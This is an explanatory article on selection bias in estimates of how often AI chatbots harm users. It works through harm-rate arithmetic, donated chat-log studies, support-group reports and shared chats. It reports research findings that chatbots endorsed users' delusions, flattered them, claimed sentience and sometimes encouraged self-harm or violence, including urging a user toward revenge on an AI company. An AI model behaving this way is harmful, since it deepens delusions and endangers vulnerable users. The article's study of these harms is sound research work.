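# Selection bias in estimates of how often AI assistants harm their users

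## What a harm rate is and how selection changes it

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that hold open-ended conversations with people. Some users have come away with delusions that the assistant encouraged, and a few have hurt themselves or died. A harm rate measures how common such outcomes are. It is the number of cases in which harm occurred (the numerator) divided by the number in which it could have occurred (the denominator), over a stated period. Much of the public evidence consists of cases that came to light because something had gone wrong. These cases provide a numerator, usually an incomplete one, but no denominator. Selection bias is the error that comes from treating them as a fair sample of users.

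Published harm figures can differ widely and all be right, because they come from samples selected in different ways. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 2026) studied the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them, by their own or their family's account. Every log contained delusional thinking, because the study was designed to examine delusional conversations and excluded logs with no evidence of delusions. The other two figures come from ordinary traffic, where most people are talking about other things. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) found severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of 1.5 million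 Claude conversations.

### Three quantities that share one name

Part of the confusion about harm rates comes from people using "harm" to mean at least three different things. A sign of distress is text suggesting that a user is in crisis or deluded, whether or not the assistant contributed. An assistant failure is a reply that breaks a stated standard of good behaviour, whether or not it hurt anyone. Attributable harm is harm that would not have happened, or would have been milder, without the assistant.

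A sign of distress, a failure by the assistant and attributable harm can each occur without the others. Someone who writes about suicide and gets a careful reply that includes a crisis line has shown a sign of distress, but the assistant has not failed. A tester who sends a scripted plea for help can record a failure when nobody is in distress. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched a public database of AI incidents for chatbot cases involving self-harm and found that three of the twelve matching reports from 2025 were safety tests. Attributable harm can also follow from replies that break no written rule, such as months of pleasant agreement with a person who is developing an obsession.

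Rates from the same dataset can differ several-fold depending on what is counted. In the Claude sample, about one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, which describes the person's condition. The 0.076% figure counts conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief, and found it in 0.048% of conversations. That figure is not a subset of the 0.076%, because they checked every conversation with moderate or severe potential. Even the 0.048% does not measure harm attributable to Claude, since a transcript cannot show what the user would have come to believe without it.

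Attributable harm is the hardest of the three to measure because that comparison is missing. Mental illness exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, so any service with enough users will carry conversations with people who are ill, however well its assistant responds. Adolescents prone to depression may also seek out chatbots, which would produce a correlation between chatbot use and depression even if chatbot use had no effect on it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) raises that problem and also objects to platform data in general, because such data cover only active users. It likens the practice to studying smoking with data from cigarette purchasers alone. The objection is strong for attributable harm, because the estimate needs data on people who did not use the product. It is much weaker for a rate of distress or failures per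 active user, because a company's own logs contain the right denominator.

### Units and periods

A rate also needs a unit. Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone monitoring AI incidents should first define who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts, and over what period. In their example, the units at risk are US conversations in which a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the event is a failure, in which the assistant encourages those thoughts or does not discourage them. They estimate that assistants failed in about 2.4 million of 4 million such conversations in 2024 and about 4 million of 12 million in 2025. The failure rate fell from 60% to 33%, but a reader given only the number of failures, which rose by a factor of 1.7, would conclude that assistants were getting worse.

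The numbers in that example are less reliable than the point it illustrates. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of failures from OpenAI's results for "challenging" conversations about suicide. OpenAI chooses its test conversations because they are likely to produce a bad reply, and warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The calculation therefore relies on a selected sample, which probably inflates the failure counts. It also starts from OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who have conversations about suicide, then treats those users as a number of conversations, though Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that one user may have several.

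How much the unit matters shows in OpenAI's own figures, which give the same signs by user and by message. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear for 0.07% of weekly users but in 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT the figures are 0.15% and 0.03%. The gap arises because one flagged message is enough to flag a user for the week, while that user's other messages still swell the denominator of the message rate. If the average user sends M messages a week, the psychosis figures imply that a flagged user sends M/7 flagged ones: five, say, when M is 35. (OpenAI's pair for suicide, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, is a poorer comparison, because the user figure covers only explicit indicators and the message figure takes in implicit ones.)

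Lengthening the period has a larger effect, but its size is uncertain. Suppose 0.07% of a fixed group of people who use the service every week of the year show signs in any given week. The yearly share is also 0.07% if the same people show signs every week, about 3.6% (52 times as large) if each week's cases are different people, and somewhere in between otherwise. Comparing a rate per conversation, such as the Claude figures, with a rate per user-week also requires knowing how many conversations people have and how far the bad ones cluster in a few accounts.

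A harm rate's denominator can be limited to a subgroup without the reader noticing. Suppose 0.15% of user-weeks include talk of suicide and the assistant fails in 8% of those. These failures then occur in 0.012% of all user-weeks. Both 8% and 0.012% are legitimate harm rates, but the first measures how often the assistant fails the people who most need a good answer, and the second measures how common those failures are overall.

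Epidemiologists distinguish existing cases from new ones. *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a chapter in an open textbook from Oregon State University, defines prevalence as the share of a population that has a condition at a given time, however long ago it began. Incidence counts only new cases, among people who did not already have the condition, over a stated period. The period matters because two new cancers per hundred women would be an emergency if they occurred within a week but not if they occurred over twenty years. Prevalence roughly equals incidence multiplied by how long a case lasts. A delusional episode that lasts 26 weeks and begins in 1 user per 100,000 each week therefore produces about the same prevalence as one that lasts one week and begins in 26 per 100,000 each week.

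The published weekly shares are one-week prevalences. They count people whose delusions began that week together with people who were ill for years before opening an account. This is useful to a company deciding how many crisis specialists to hire. Incidence is the better measure for studying whether assistants cause delusions, because it counts new cases among people who were well at the start, so the exposure comes before the illness. But incidence misses the harm attributable to an assistant that makes an existing delusion worse, because someone who is already ill cannot become a new case.

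### The selection formula

Suppose a service has N users and a share p of them come to harm. Somebody gathers a sample, by whatever route, and each unharmed user has a small chance s of landing in it. A harmed user is r times as likely to land in it, with a chance of rs; r is the selection ratio. On average the sample then holds Nprs harmed users and N(1 − p)s unharmed ones. Divide the harmed by the total, and N and s cancel. What remains is the pool share q, the proportion of harmed cases within the sample:

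q = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If 1,000 of 10 million users come to harm, the true harm rate p is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If one in 100 harmed users sends in a log, but only one in 50,000 unharmed users does, the selection ratio r is 500. The collector then receives about 10 logs from harmed users and 200 from unharmed users, so the harmed share of the pool, q, is 10 out of 210, or 4.8%. For rare harms, q is close to p multiplied by r as long as that product is small, so the pool overstates the harm rate by a factor of nearly r.

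A researcher faces the problem from the other end, with q in hand and p unknown. Solving the formula for p gives

p = q / (q + r(1 − q))

and the answer depends almost entirely on r. For a pool in which 5% of cases are harmed:

| Selection ratio r | True rate p | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 1 in 5 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 20 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1 in 950 |
| 500 | 0.01% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 5,000 | 0.001% | 1 in 95,000 |

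A researcher cannot tell from the pool alone which row applies. The selection ratio, r, compares people who entered the pool with people who stayed out, and the pool contains only those who entered. Estimating r therefore requires outside information, as do all statistical methods for correcting a selected sample.

Collecting more logs in the same way does not reduce selection bias. Random error approaches zero as a study grows, but systematic error is unaffected by the study's size (Boccia, La Torre and colleagues, 2007, *A critical appraisal of epidemiological studies comes from basic knowledge*). With 10 harmed cases in 210, a 95% confidence interval for the pool share runs from about 2.6% to 8.5%. A pool a thousand times larger, gathered in the same way from a larger service, would narrow the interval to between 4.7% and 4.9%, while the true rate would still be 0.01%. Meng (2018), in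 *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Using survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng calculated that a very large sample was equivalent to a simple random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% reduction in sample size.

The size of the error is known for some vaccination surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) reports that by May 2021, a survey run through Facebook with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated first-dose Covid-19 vaccination among US adults by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses a week was 14 points too high. These errors were discovered because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had an independent count of doses. No such count exists for harm from AI assistants.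 Harm is also far rarer than vaccination, which leaves much more room for exaggeration, because an estimate of something most people have done cannot be wrong by a factor of 500.

The formula also implies that the pool share hardly changes with the true rate when a pool is heavily selected. With r at 5,000, doubling the true rate from 1% to 2% raises the pool share only from 98% to 99%. The 19 donated logs are the limiting case. A log without delusions had no chance of staying in the final sample, so r is infinite and the pool share is 100% for any true rate above zero.

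Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels, because a constant bias cancels in comparisons between two periods. In terms of odds, the formula is q/(1 − q) = r × p/(1 − p), so if r is constant, the odds in the pool and the odds in the population change by the same factor. But publicity can change r. For example, the true rate might stay at 1 in 10,000 while a wave of news coverage raises r from 50 to 500, as harmed users learn that others want to hear from them. The pool share would then rise from 0.5% to 4.8%, and harm would appear to have risen nearly tenfold.

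A classifier that flags conversations also selects them, so the same arithmetic applies. Its selection ratio, r, is the share of true cases it catches divided by the share of other conversations it flags by mistake. A classifier that catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations has an r of 95. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, fewer than 1% of the conversations it flags are real cases. Sampling randomly from all traffic therefore removes selection in how conversations are collected, but not the selection introduced by a classifier that then flags them.

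An incident database or a series of clinical case reports contains only cases of harm, so the pool share is 100% by definition and only the count is informative. That count is the product of three factors, which Mengesha and colleagues say raw incident counts conflate: the number of units exposed, the harm rate, and the chance that a harmed case is recorded. Their search of the AI Incident Database found two individual cases of suicide linked to chatbots in 2024, and six of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 2025. Their estimate of relevant conversations also tripled over the same period. An unchanged harm rate could explain the rise, but so could a falling rate combined with more frequent reporting. Even if reporting had held steady, these counts would be too small to show whether the harm rate changed.

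### Names for the common biases

Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to enter a sample for reasons related to the outcome. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that when researchers asked users of the companion service Character.AI to donate their chat histories, those with higher well-being were less likely to do so.

Survivorship bias arises when a count includes only people who are still present and able to be counted. For example, a count of this week's active users leaves out anyone who has died, gone into hospital or stopped using the service.

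Berkson's bias arises when researchers draw a sample from hospital patients, because what brings people into hospital can create or hide a link between two conditions. In one study that Boccia and colleagues describe, smoking appeared to raise the odds of bladder cancer by 30% when the comparison group was other patients, and by 78% once the researchers removed patients with lung disease, who are more likely to smoke.

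Ascertainment is the process of noticing, asking about and recording a case, and it causes bias when some cases are more likely than others to go through it. According to *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*, publicity about heart inflammation after a Covid-19 vaccine probably led to the detection of mild cases that might have gone unreported had they occurred before the injection.

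These categories overlap. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* illustrates selection bias with people who refer themselves to a study knowing that they had the exposure and suspecting that they have the outcome. A person who donates chat logs after reading about chatbot delusions fits that description, which combines self-selection with ascertainment.

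Selection can make unrelated things look causally linked, as well as distort a rate. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes two senses of "selection bias". In descriptive work it means an unrepresentative sample, and in causal work it means that the exposure and the outcome both affect who gets into the sample. Suppose that a tenth of people with psychosis use a chatbot heavily, the same share as in the general public, so that heavy use and psychosis are unrelated. Clinicians find the chatbot cases interesting and write up half of them, but only one in a hundred of the others. The selection ratio is 50, and the formula gives a pool share of 85%. A reader of the case literature would see heavy chatbot use in 85% of psychosis cases, when the real figure is 10%, and would reasonably but wrongly suspect that heavy use causes psychosis.

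### When selection lowers the estimate

The selection ratio can also fall below 1, which makes the estimate too low. If harmed users are a fifth as likely as others to enter a sample, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 appears as about 1 in 5,000. Medical researchers call a mild form of this the healthy volunteer effect, in which people who agree to take part in a study are healthier than those who refuse.

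Harms from AI assistants most likely go uncounted because users don't report them or don't realize they happened. A user who sends a message that Claude drafted and regrets it a week later may never tell Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their estimates of how often distortion took hold are probably a lower bound, even though they sampled conversations at random, because the evidence of harm lay outside the transcripts. Other users stay quiet out of shame, and when a user has died, researchers can learn of the case only if a relative finds the logs and shares them.

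A single source can overestimate some harms and underestimate others. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow, diffuse ones. In such a database, r may be very high for a teenager's suicide and close to zero for an adult who gradually stops seeing friends. Calls for donated logs also miss some harms. Moore and colleagues describe their participants as people willing and able to report psychological harm. Someone who still believes their delusion would not answer a call for people harmed by a chatbot.

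## Chat logs and reports from people who say they were harmed

Donated chat logs show most closely how a harmful conversation unfolds. The 19 logs that Moore and colleagues collected contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Several users came to believe they had made discoveries in physics or mathematics, and one began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The study's percentages describe what happened within these episodes, so they can't show how common such episodes are.

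### What the 19 logs contain

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs, drew up 53 candidate features from them and narrowed the list to 28 codes. Each code is a yes-or-no judgement about one message, such as whether the user expresses suicidal thoughts or the chatbot claims to have feelings. The logs were too long to label by hand, so the team had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score each message from 0 to 10 on each code, with the three preceding messages as context. They counted a score above a cutoff as a yes.

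The team then checked the model against human raters on 560 messages. Agreement between the model and the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was .566. The humans agreed with one another only slightly better, at .613 on a similar scale. The team had picked half of the messages because the model had flagged them, and the other half at random. In the random half, the model flagged 49 messages and the human majority flagged only 25, so many of the published rates are probably too high.

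| What the message does | Average share across the 19 users |
|---|---|
| User expresses a delusional belief | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot endorses a delusional belief | 29.4% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user's views | 65% of chatbot messages |

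These averages give every user equal weight, although one log holds 31% of all the messages and the five shortest together hold less than 1%. Giving every message equal weight instead barely changes the figure for users' delusional messages. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, pooled the messages from the same 19 people and found that 15.3% of what users wrote was delusional. Romantic messages from the chatbots were more common in the longer logs, so the 45,086 flagged messages make up about 21.5% of everything the chatbots sent, compared with an average of 9.1% across users.

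The most widely quoted results are about users in crisis and are based on few messages. Two researchers read every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 about hurting others. Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. Only three of the 19 users wrote more than four suicidal messages, and only two wrote more than four violent ones.

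The March 2026 preprint gives two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violence, 17% in the text and 33.3% in a chart. The summary that Moore and colleagues published with the final version, for the computing conference FAccT, gives 33.3% for encouraging violence and 16.7% for discouraging it, so the preprint's 17% looks like the discouragement figure in the wrong place.

Even the 33.3% figure is uncertain, because it corresponds to only about 28 of the 82 violent messages and the team relied on the model to classify the replies. When human raters checked ten messages that the model had flagged as encouraging violence, they agreed with three. If only three in ten of the flagged replies did encourage violence, the rate would be about 10%. The model may be more accurate on replies that directly follow a confirmed threat, and ten messages are too few to tell. The logs do show that a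 chatbot sometimes encouraged a user who was talking about killing people. In one case, a user wanted revenge on an AI company for "killing" his AI girlfriend, and the chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first and then taking revenge with her beside him.

### How a log entered the study

A log had to pass several filters to reach the dataset, and most of them favoured severe harm.

From September 2025 to January 2026, the researchers recruited volunteers for a survey they described as a study of how chatbots interact with users and whether they sometimes cause unintended harm. SPIRALS, the Stanford-led group behind the work, asks at the top of its website, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" Contented users have no reason to reply, and neither do people whose lives got much worse but who blame a divorce or a lost job.

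Many of the logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. People who join such a group have usually recognised that something went wrong, connected it with a chatbot and looked for others in the same position. Users who recovered from a brief episode on their own are unlikely to join.

Journalists referred other participants after investigating their cases. The journalists' reporting corroborated the events in the logs, which makes these cases better documented than self-reports. But reporters look for striking stories, so this route favours dramatic cases.

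The researchers then dropped logs in languages other than English and files that were hard to parse, such as images. This filter has no obvious connection with severity, but it limits the findings to English speakers. In 11 of the 19 remaining logs, the researchers could see which model the user was talking to. The other eight, mostly PDFs and text documents, lack this information but contain less than 6% of the messages.

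Finally, the researchers excluded logs without delusions. They did not report separately how many logs this removed, so readers cannot tell how many people who reported some other harm, such as dependence or a ruined relationship, were left out of the results.

This last filter makes some of the findings partly circular. Moore and colleagues report that all 19 users treated the chatbot as a person and misunderstood whether it was sentient. Both are among the eight codes they class as delusional, and the study excluded logs that showed none of the eight. A log could have qualified by showing one of the others, so the filter didn't guarantee this result, but it made it much more likely.

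Even without this circularity, a finding that holds for every participant would be weak evidence about other users. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 users comes to harm and that every harmed user has seen the chatbot claim to be sentient. If half of unharmed users have also seen this, the risk for someone who sees it is about 1 in 5,000, too low for the claim to be a useful warning sign. If only 1% of unharmed users have seen it, the risk is about 1 in 100. The 19 logs fit both possibilities equally well because they include no unharmed users. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of their codes also occur in ordinary conversations, and they warn against using the codes to tell delusional logs from others.

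### How quickly the logs go out of date

The logs also come mostly from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accounts for 81% of the messages where the model is known. Its successor, GPT-5, accounts for 11.8%. Later models can behave very differently. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from 18 of the participants, one user message at a time, and scored the replies. Chatbot replies in the original excerpts showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, 86.2% of the time, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

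Most of that drop does not come from better models. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies whose model is known, yet when the researchers ran it on the excerpts, its rate was 50.3%. They had chosen the excerpts because the original replies were bad. A chatbot's replies vary between attempts, so a new reply to the same excerpt will tend to look better even if the model has not changed. The original service may also have differed from the test, for example by remembering earlier conversations. The fair comparison for GPT-5.4 is therefore with GPT-4o's 50.3%. GPT-5.4's rate is about a third of that, and less than a fifth of the original 86.2%.

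Newer models are not always safer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviour in 64.1% of replies, more than GPT-4o, while the older GPT-4 Turbo showed it in 32.3%. A model's name may not identify a stable product either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, 2026) tested the same developer access point twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had reversed. A rate measured on logs from 2025 may therefore be wrong for the same service a few months later, even if the people who donated the logs were representative of users.

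### Reports that need no log

Submitting a written report requires less of people than sharing a chat log, so more people do it. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the Human Line Project collected accounts of harm through a form on its website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of these accounts, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others close to a user. Two raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third settled disagreements.

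The raters found delusions clearly present in 102 of the 185 reports (55%). In 50 of those 102 (49%), the account also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Both figures are uncertain. The raters agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present (kappa = 0.52), since a short account written afterwards may not reveal how firmly someone held a belief. The validation figure is probably too low for these cases, because some reporters may not have seen the validation or thought to mention it.

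Both this study and the study of donated logs drew on the Human Line Project, but delusions appear in 100% of the logs and 55% of the reports, and belief in a conscious AI appears in 100% of the logs and 31% of the reports. Part of the difference comes from the method, because a researcher with a complete log can find a single remark that a short report would leave out. The entry rules also matter, because Morrin and colleagues kept reports without delusions, many of which the earlier study's rule would have excluded.

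Morrin and colleagues' sample is also selected, because every report came from somebody who had found a support group's website and believed that a chatbot had done harm. Removing duplicates, empty entries and accounts with too little detail cut the 137 reports from users by 31% and the 100 reports from other people by 10%. If people in a bad state write less coherent accounts, this screening removed some of the worst cases. The researchers describe the work as a search for early warning signals and say that it does not estimate prevalence.

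### Who is missing

Users and the people around them describe different harms.

| Feature of the report | From users (95) | From people close to them (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Symptoms still continuing | 6.3% | 26.7% |
| Recovery | 8.4% | 0% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
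| Used the chatbot for companionship | 31.6% | 7.8% |

The questions may have caused some of these gaps. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, which would raise that figure. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the difference between the 55% of users and the 9% of the others who reported a psychiatric diagnosis does not show who was ill beforehand.

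Loss of insight is harder to explain that way, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about it. People who have lost insight can't recognise that their beliefs might be symptoms of illness, so they see nothing to report. Morrin and colleagues raise this possibility and also a simpler one, that relatives write in about more serious cases. The hospital figures count somewhat against the simpler explanation, because relatives should then have reported many more admissions, but the figures for the two groups are almost equal.

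Relatives see someone withdraw and stop sleeping, but they rarely see the conversation, which would explain why they said the chatbot encouraged harm in only one of their 90 reports in the table. They may be especially likely to miss cases involving minors, since 12 users under 18 reported for themselves, while relatives and friends reported one. A study that relied only on families would undercount harmful replies, but leaving families out would undercount people who are still deluded.

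Users who died cannot report, so their deaths appear only in reports from other people. Four of the 90 reports from relatives and others describe a suicide. This is a form of survivorship bias, but it does not always make deaths look rarer than they are. Suppose that 1,000 users come to harm, of whom 600 regain insight, 380 remain deluded and 20 die. If 5% of the recovered users, 0.5% of those still deluded and the families of a quarter of the dead write in, the collection will include about 30 reports from recovered users, 2 from users who are still deluded and 5 about users who died. Deaths then make up about 14% of the reports but 2% of the harmed users, while people who are still deluded make up about 5% of the reports but 38% of the harmed users. The four suicides therefore cannot be used to estimate a death rate, even among users who come to harm.

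Log donation also misses people who deleted their conversations, perhaps from shame or to make a clean break, and people who no longer have access to their accounts, though both groups can still fill in a report form.

These absences also affect the apparent timing of harm. In most of the 86 reports with a usable date, the reported onset was in the second or third quarter of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. They add that growing use could explain the cluster. Delayed reporting could explain some of the decline late in 2025, because some people may not yet have realised that they had anything to report. Symptoms lasted a median of four months in the reports that gave a length, and somebody who became deluded in November 2025 and stayed so for that long would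 still have been ill when collection ended on February 2.

### What logs from harmed users can establish

Even without a comparison group, logs are good evidence about the order of events, such as whether a user brought up a delusional idea before the chatbot did, or whether a conversation began as fiction and turned into belief. Interviews add background. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Many had begun with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or joint work on grand theories. Moore and colleagues interviewed many of their log donors for that study, so the agreement between the interviews and the logs is not an independent replication.

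Logs can also reveal associations, but their size depends on the comparison. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages as it was on average across all 19 users. Some users had romantic relationships with the chatbot and others hardly mentioned romance, so part of the 7.4 reflects differences between users. Comparing the messages after a romantic remark with the same user's other conversations would account for those differences.

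Mehta and colleagues come closer to this. Their model predicts whether each message will be delusional from the delusional messages before it, and allows each user to have a different starting level. The model fitted far better when it included an influence from chatbot to user than when it did not. A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but half of that effect was gone within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's earlier messages had the most persistent influence, which was on its own later messages and had a half-life of about two and a half turns, so a chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to keep endorsing it.

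In the model, delusional replies help to predict what the user writes next, but this does not show that they cause it. Someone who has not slept for three days may grow more deluded over an evening and draw increasingly strange replies. Those replies would come before the worst messages without having caused them. Mehta and colleagues point out that inducing delusions to test this would be unethical.

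Selection can distort these patterns too. Users who drop a strange idea when the chatbot disagrees, or who don't take its agreement seriously, are unlikely to join a support group. The logs come from people whose conversations went badly, so they probably overstate how strongly a typical user responds to a chatbot's endorsement.

The case-crossover design, used in epidemiology, is a stricter way of using each person as their own comparison. It compares a short period just before the harm began with an earlier period in the same person's life. Suppose that 12 people had all-night sessions with a chatbot in the week before their delusions began but not in an ordinary week two months earlier, and that 3 people had them only in the earlier week. People with the same pattern in both weeks don't affect the estimate, so the odds ratio is 12 divided by 3, or 4. The design controls for everything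 about a person that stays fixed, such as family history, but not for things that change. Early mania, for example, can itself keep somebody up all night with a chatbot. The donated logs could support such a study for some users, because the eleven with dates span between about one and three years. The hard part would be deciding when each delusion began.

Logs from harmed users are most useful as a source of tests. A single conversation can prove that a failure is possible, and developers can then check whether a new model repeats it. The length of the original conversation also matters. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages before the usual excerpt in the *DelusionEval* tests, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%, an increase that a test built from short invented prompts would have missed.

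### Adding users who came to no harm

Most of the limits of these logs come from the lack of a comparison group. Researchers could create a case-control study by adding logs from heavy users who came to no harm. Such a study compares the past exposures of people who have an outcome (the cases) with those of people who do not (the controls). The controls would have to come from the same services and period as the cases, and the researchers would have to collect and code both sets of logs in the same way. Ideally, the coders would not know which logs came from cases and which from controls.

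Suppose the chatbot claimed to be sentient in the logs of 60 out of 100 cases, before their delusions began, and in the logs of 20 out of 100 controls. The odds of exposure are 60 to 40 (1.5) among the cases and 20 to 80 (0.25) among the controls, so the odds ratio is 6. When harm is rare and the controls represent unharmed users, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, which means that users who see such claims are harmed about six times as often as users who do not.

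The study would not give a harm rate. Harmed users would make up half the sample only because the researchers recruited equal numbers of cases and controls. With 1,000 controls instead of 100, the harmed share would fall to 9% while the odds ratio stayed the same. To turn the odds ratio into a risk, researchers need an overall harm rate from another source. If 1 in 10,000 users comes to harm and a fifth of users see claims of sentience, an odds ratio of 6 implies a risk of about 3 in 10,000 for those who see them and 0.5 in 10,000 for those who don't. If the claims really caused the difference, removing them would prevent about half of all cases. Researchers could calculate that fraction from the case-control data alone, even if they didn't know the overall harm rate.

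Even if only one case in a thousand donates a log, the odds ratio is unaffected as long as exposed and unexposed cases are equally likely to donate. But stories about seemingly conscious chatbots have been widely publicised, and users who recognise themselves in those stories may be more likely to come forward. If harmed users who saw claims of sentience are twice as likely to donate as other harmed users, a true odds ratio of 3 will appear as 6.

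Choosing heavy users as controls keeps differences in the amount of use from being mistaken for effects of what the chatbot said, but it also stops the study from measuring whether heavy use is itself harmful. It can also hide part of the effect of the chatbot's behaviour. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same stage. If romance does harm partly by keeping people talking, a study that compares only people who talk equally long will miss that part of the harm.

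A planned study would change how chat logs are collected. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2026) announced that its psychiatrists would work with Stanford researchers to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. The study was due to start later in 2026, and no results appear to have come out by early December. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists, describes three possible links between chatbots and psychosis. Heavy use might be a symptom, just as one of Sarma's patients takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. It might also set off psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen an illness or bring it on sooner in someone already susceptible.

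Dated treatment records would help separate these possibilities because they can show whether symptoms came before the heavy use. Patients could also take part without believing that a chatbot had harmed them, so the study could include people who used one throughout an illness with no ill effect. Sarma hopes to find markers in the logs that predict an acute crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. Patients' logs could suggest such markers, but every participant would already be ill, so measuring how often a marker raises a false alarm would require logs from the far larger number of users who are well.

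## Shared conversations and viral screenshots

Publicly shared chats include some users whom donated logs miss, such as those who still believe that ChatGPT helped them discover new physics and want everyone to read the conversation. Researchers and newspapers have collected more than 100,000 chats that became public through links or screenshots. Users chose these chats from a far larger number, and other people then chose which ones to pass on.

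### How a chat becomes public

A chat usually reaches a wide audience in four stages. The user finds it worth keeping, makes a link or takes a screenshot, and posts it where strangers can see it. Other users, or a social network's ranking algorithm, then spread it. The table shows how many chats of three kinds get through each stage. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements, and each percentage is a share of the chats that passed the previous stage.

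| Stage | Ordinary chat | Alarming chat the user wants to show | Alarming chat the user is ashamed of |
|---|---|---|---|
| User finds it worth keeping | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| User makes a link or screenshot | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| User posts it publicly | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| It spreads widely | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| All four stages | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 10 million |
| Selection ratio | 1 | 480 | 0.2 |

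An alarming chat that the user wants to show others is between 3 and 10 times as likely as an ordinary one to get through each stage. Each of these ratios is fairly modest, but they multiply (4 × 4 × 3 × 10) to a selection ratio of 480. If 1 in 10,000 chats is of this kind, such chats will make up about 1 in 210 of those that people post and 1 in 22 of those that spread widely. For someone who knows chatbots mainly from social media, they would then be about 450 times as common among the chats they see as among all chats.

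The result can reverse when users are ashamed to share a chat. Chats in the last column spread just as easily once they are public, but so few users post them that they are under-represented by a factor of five.

The ratio also depends on where a researcher collects the chats. Viral screenshots have been through all four stages, but a set of shared links has been through only the first two or three, which gives a ratio of 16 or 48 in the middle column.

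*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about the last stage. It covers 182,707 public threads from the social network X in which users talked to Grok, the site's built-in chatbot. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than posts by people. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone is part of the reason, citing earlier research that strong emotion helps content spread. But they did not compare Grok's alarming replies with its dull ones, so the tenfold preference in the table remains an assumption.

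### Collections of shared links

The earliest large collection, ShareGPT, came from a Chrome extension that let people share their ChatGPT conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) analysed two versions of it, downloaded in April and June 2023. Users chose which conversations to share, so the collection lacks the rest of each person's history.

Where people post links can largely determine what a sample contains. *DevGPT* (2023) gathered ChatGPT links that software developers had posted on the code-hosting site GitHub and the forum Hacker News. Of the 692 working links in notes attached to code changes, 674 (97%) led to a conversation containing code. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes coding as a niche activity among ChatGPT's consumer users. The 97% figure obviously reflects where the links were posted and not how often people use ChatGPT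 for programming, but this kind of selection is much harder to notice in a general collection of links.

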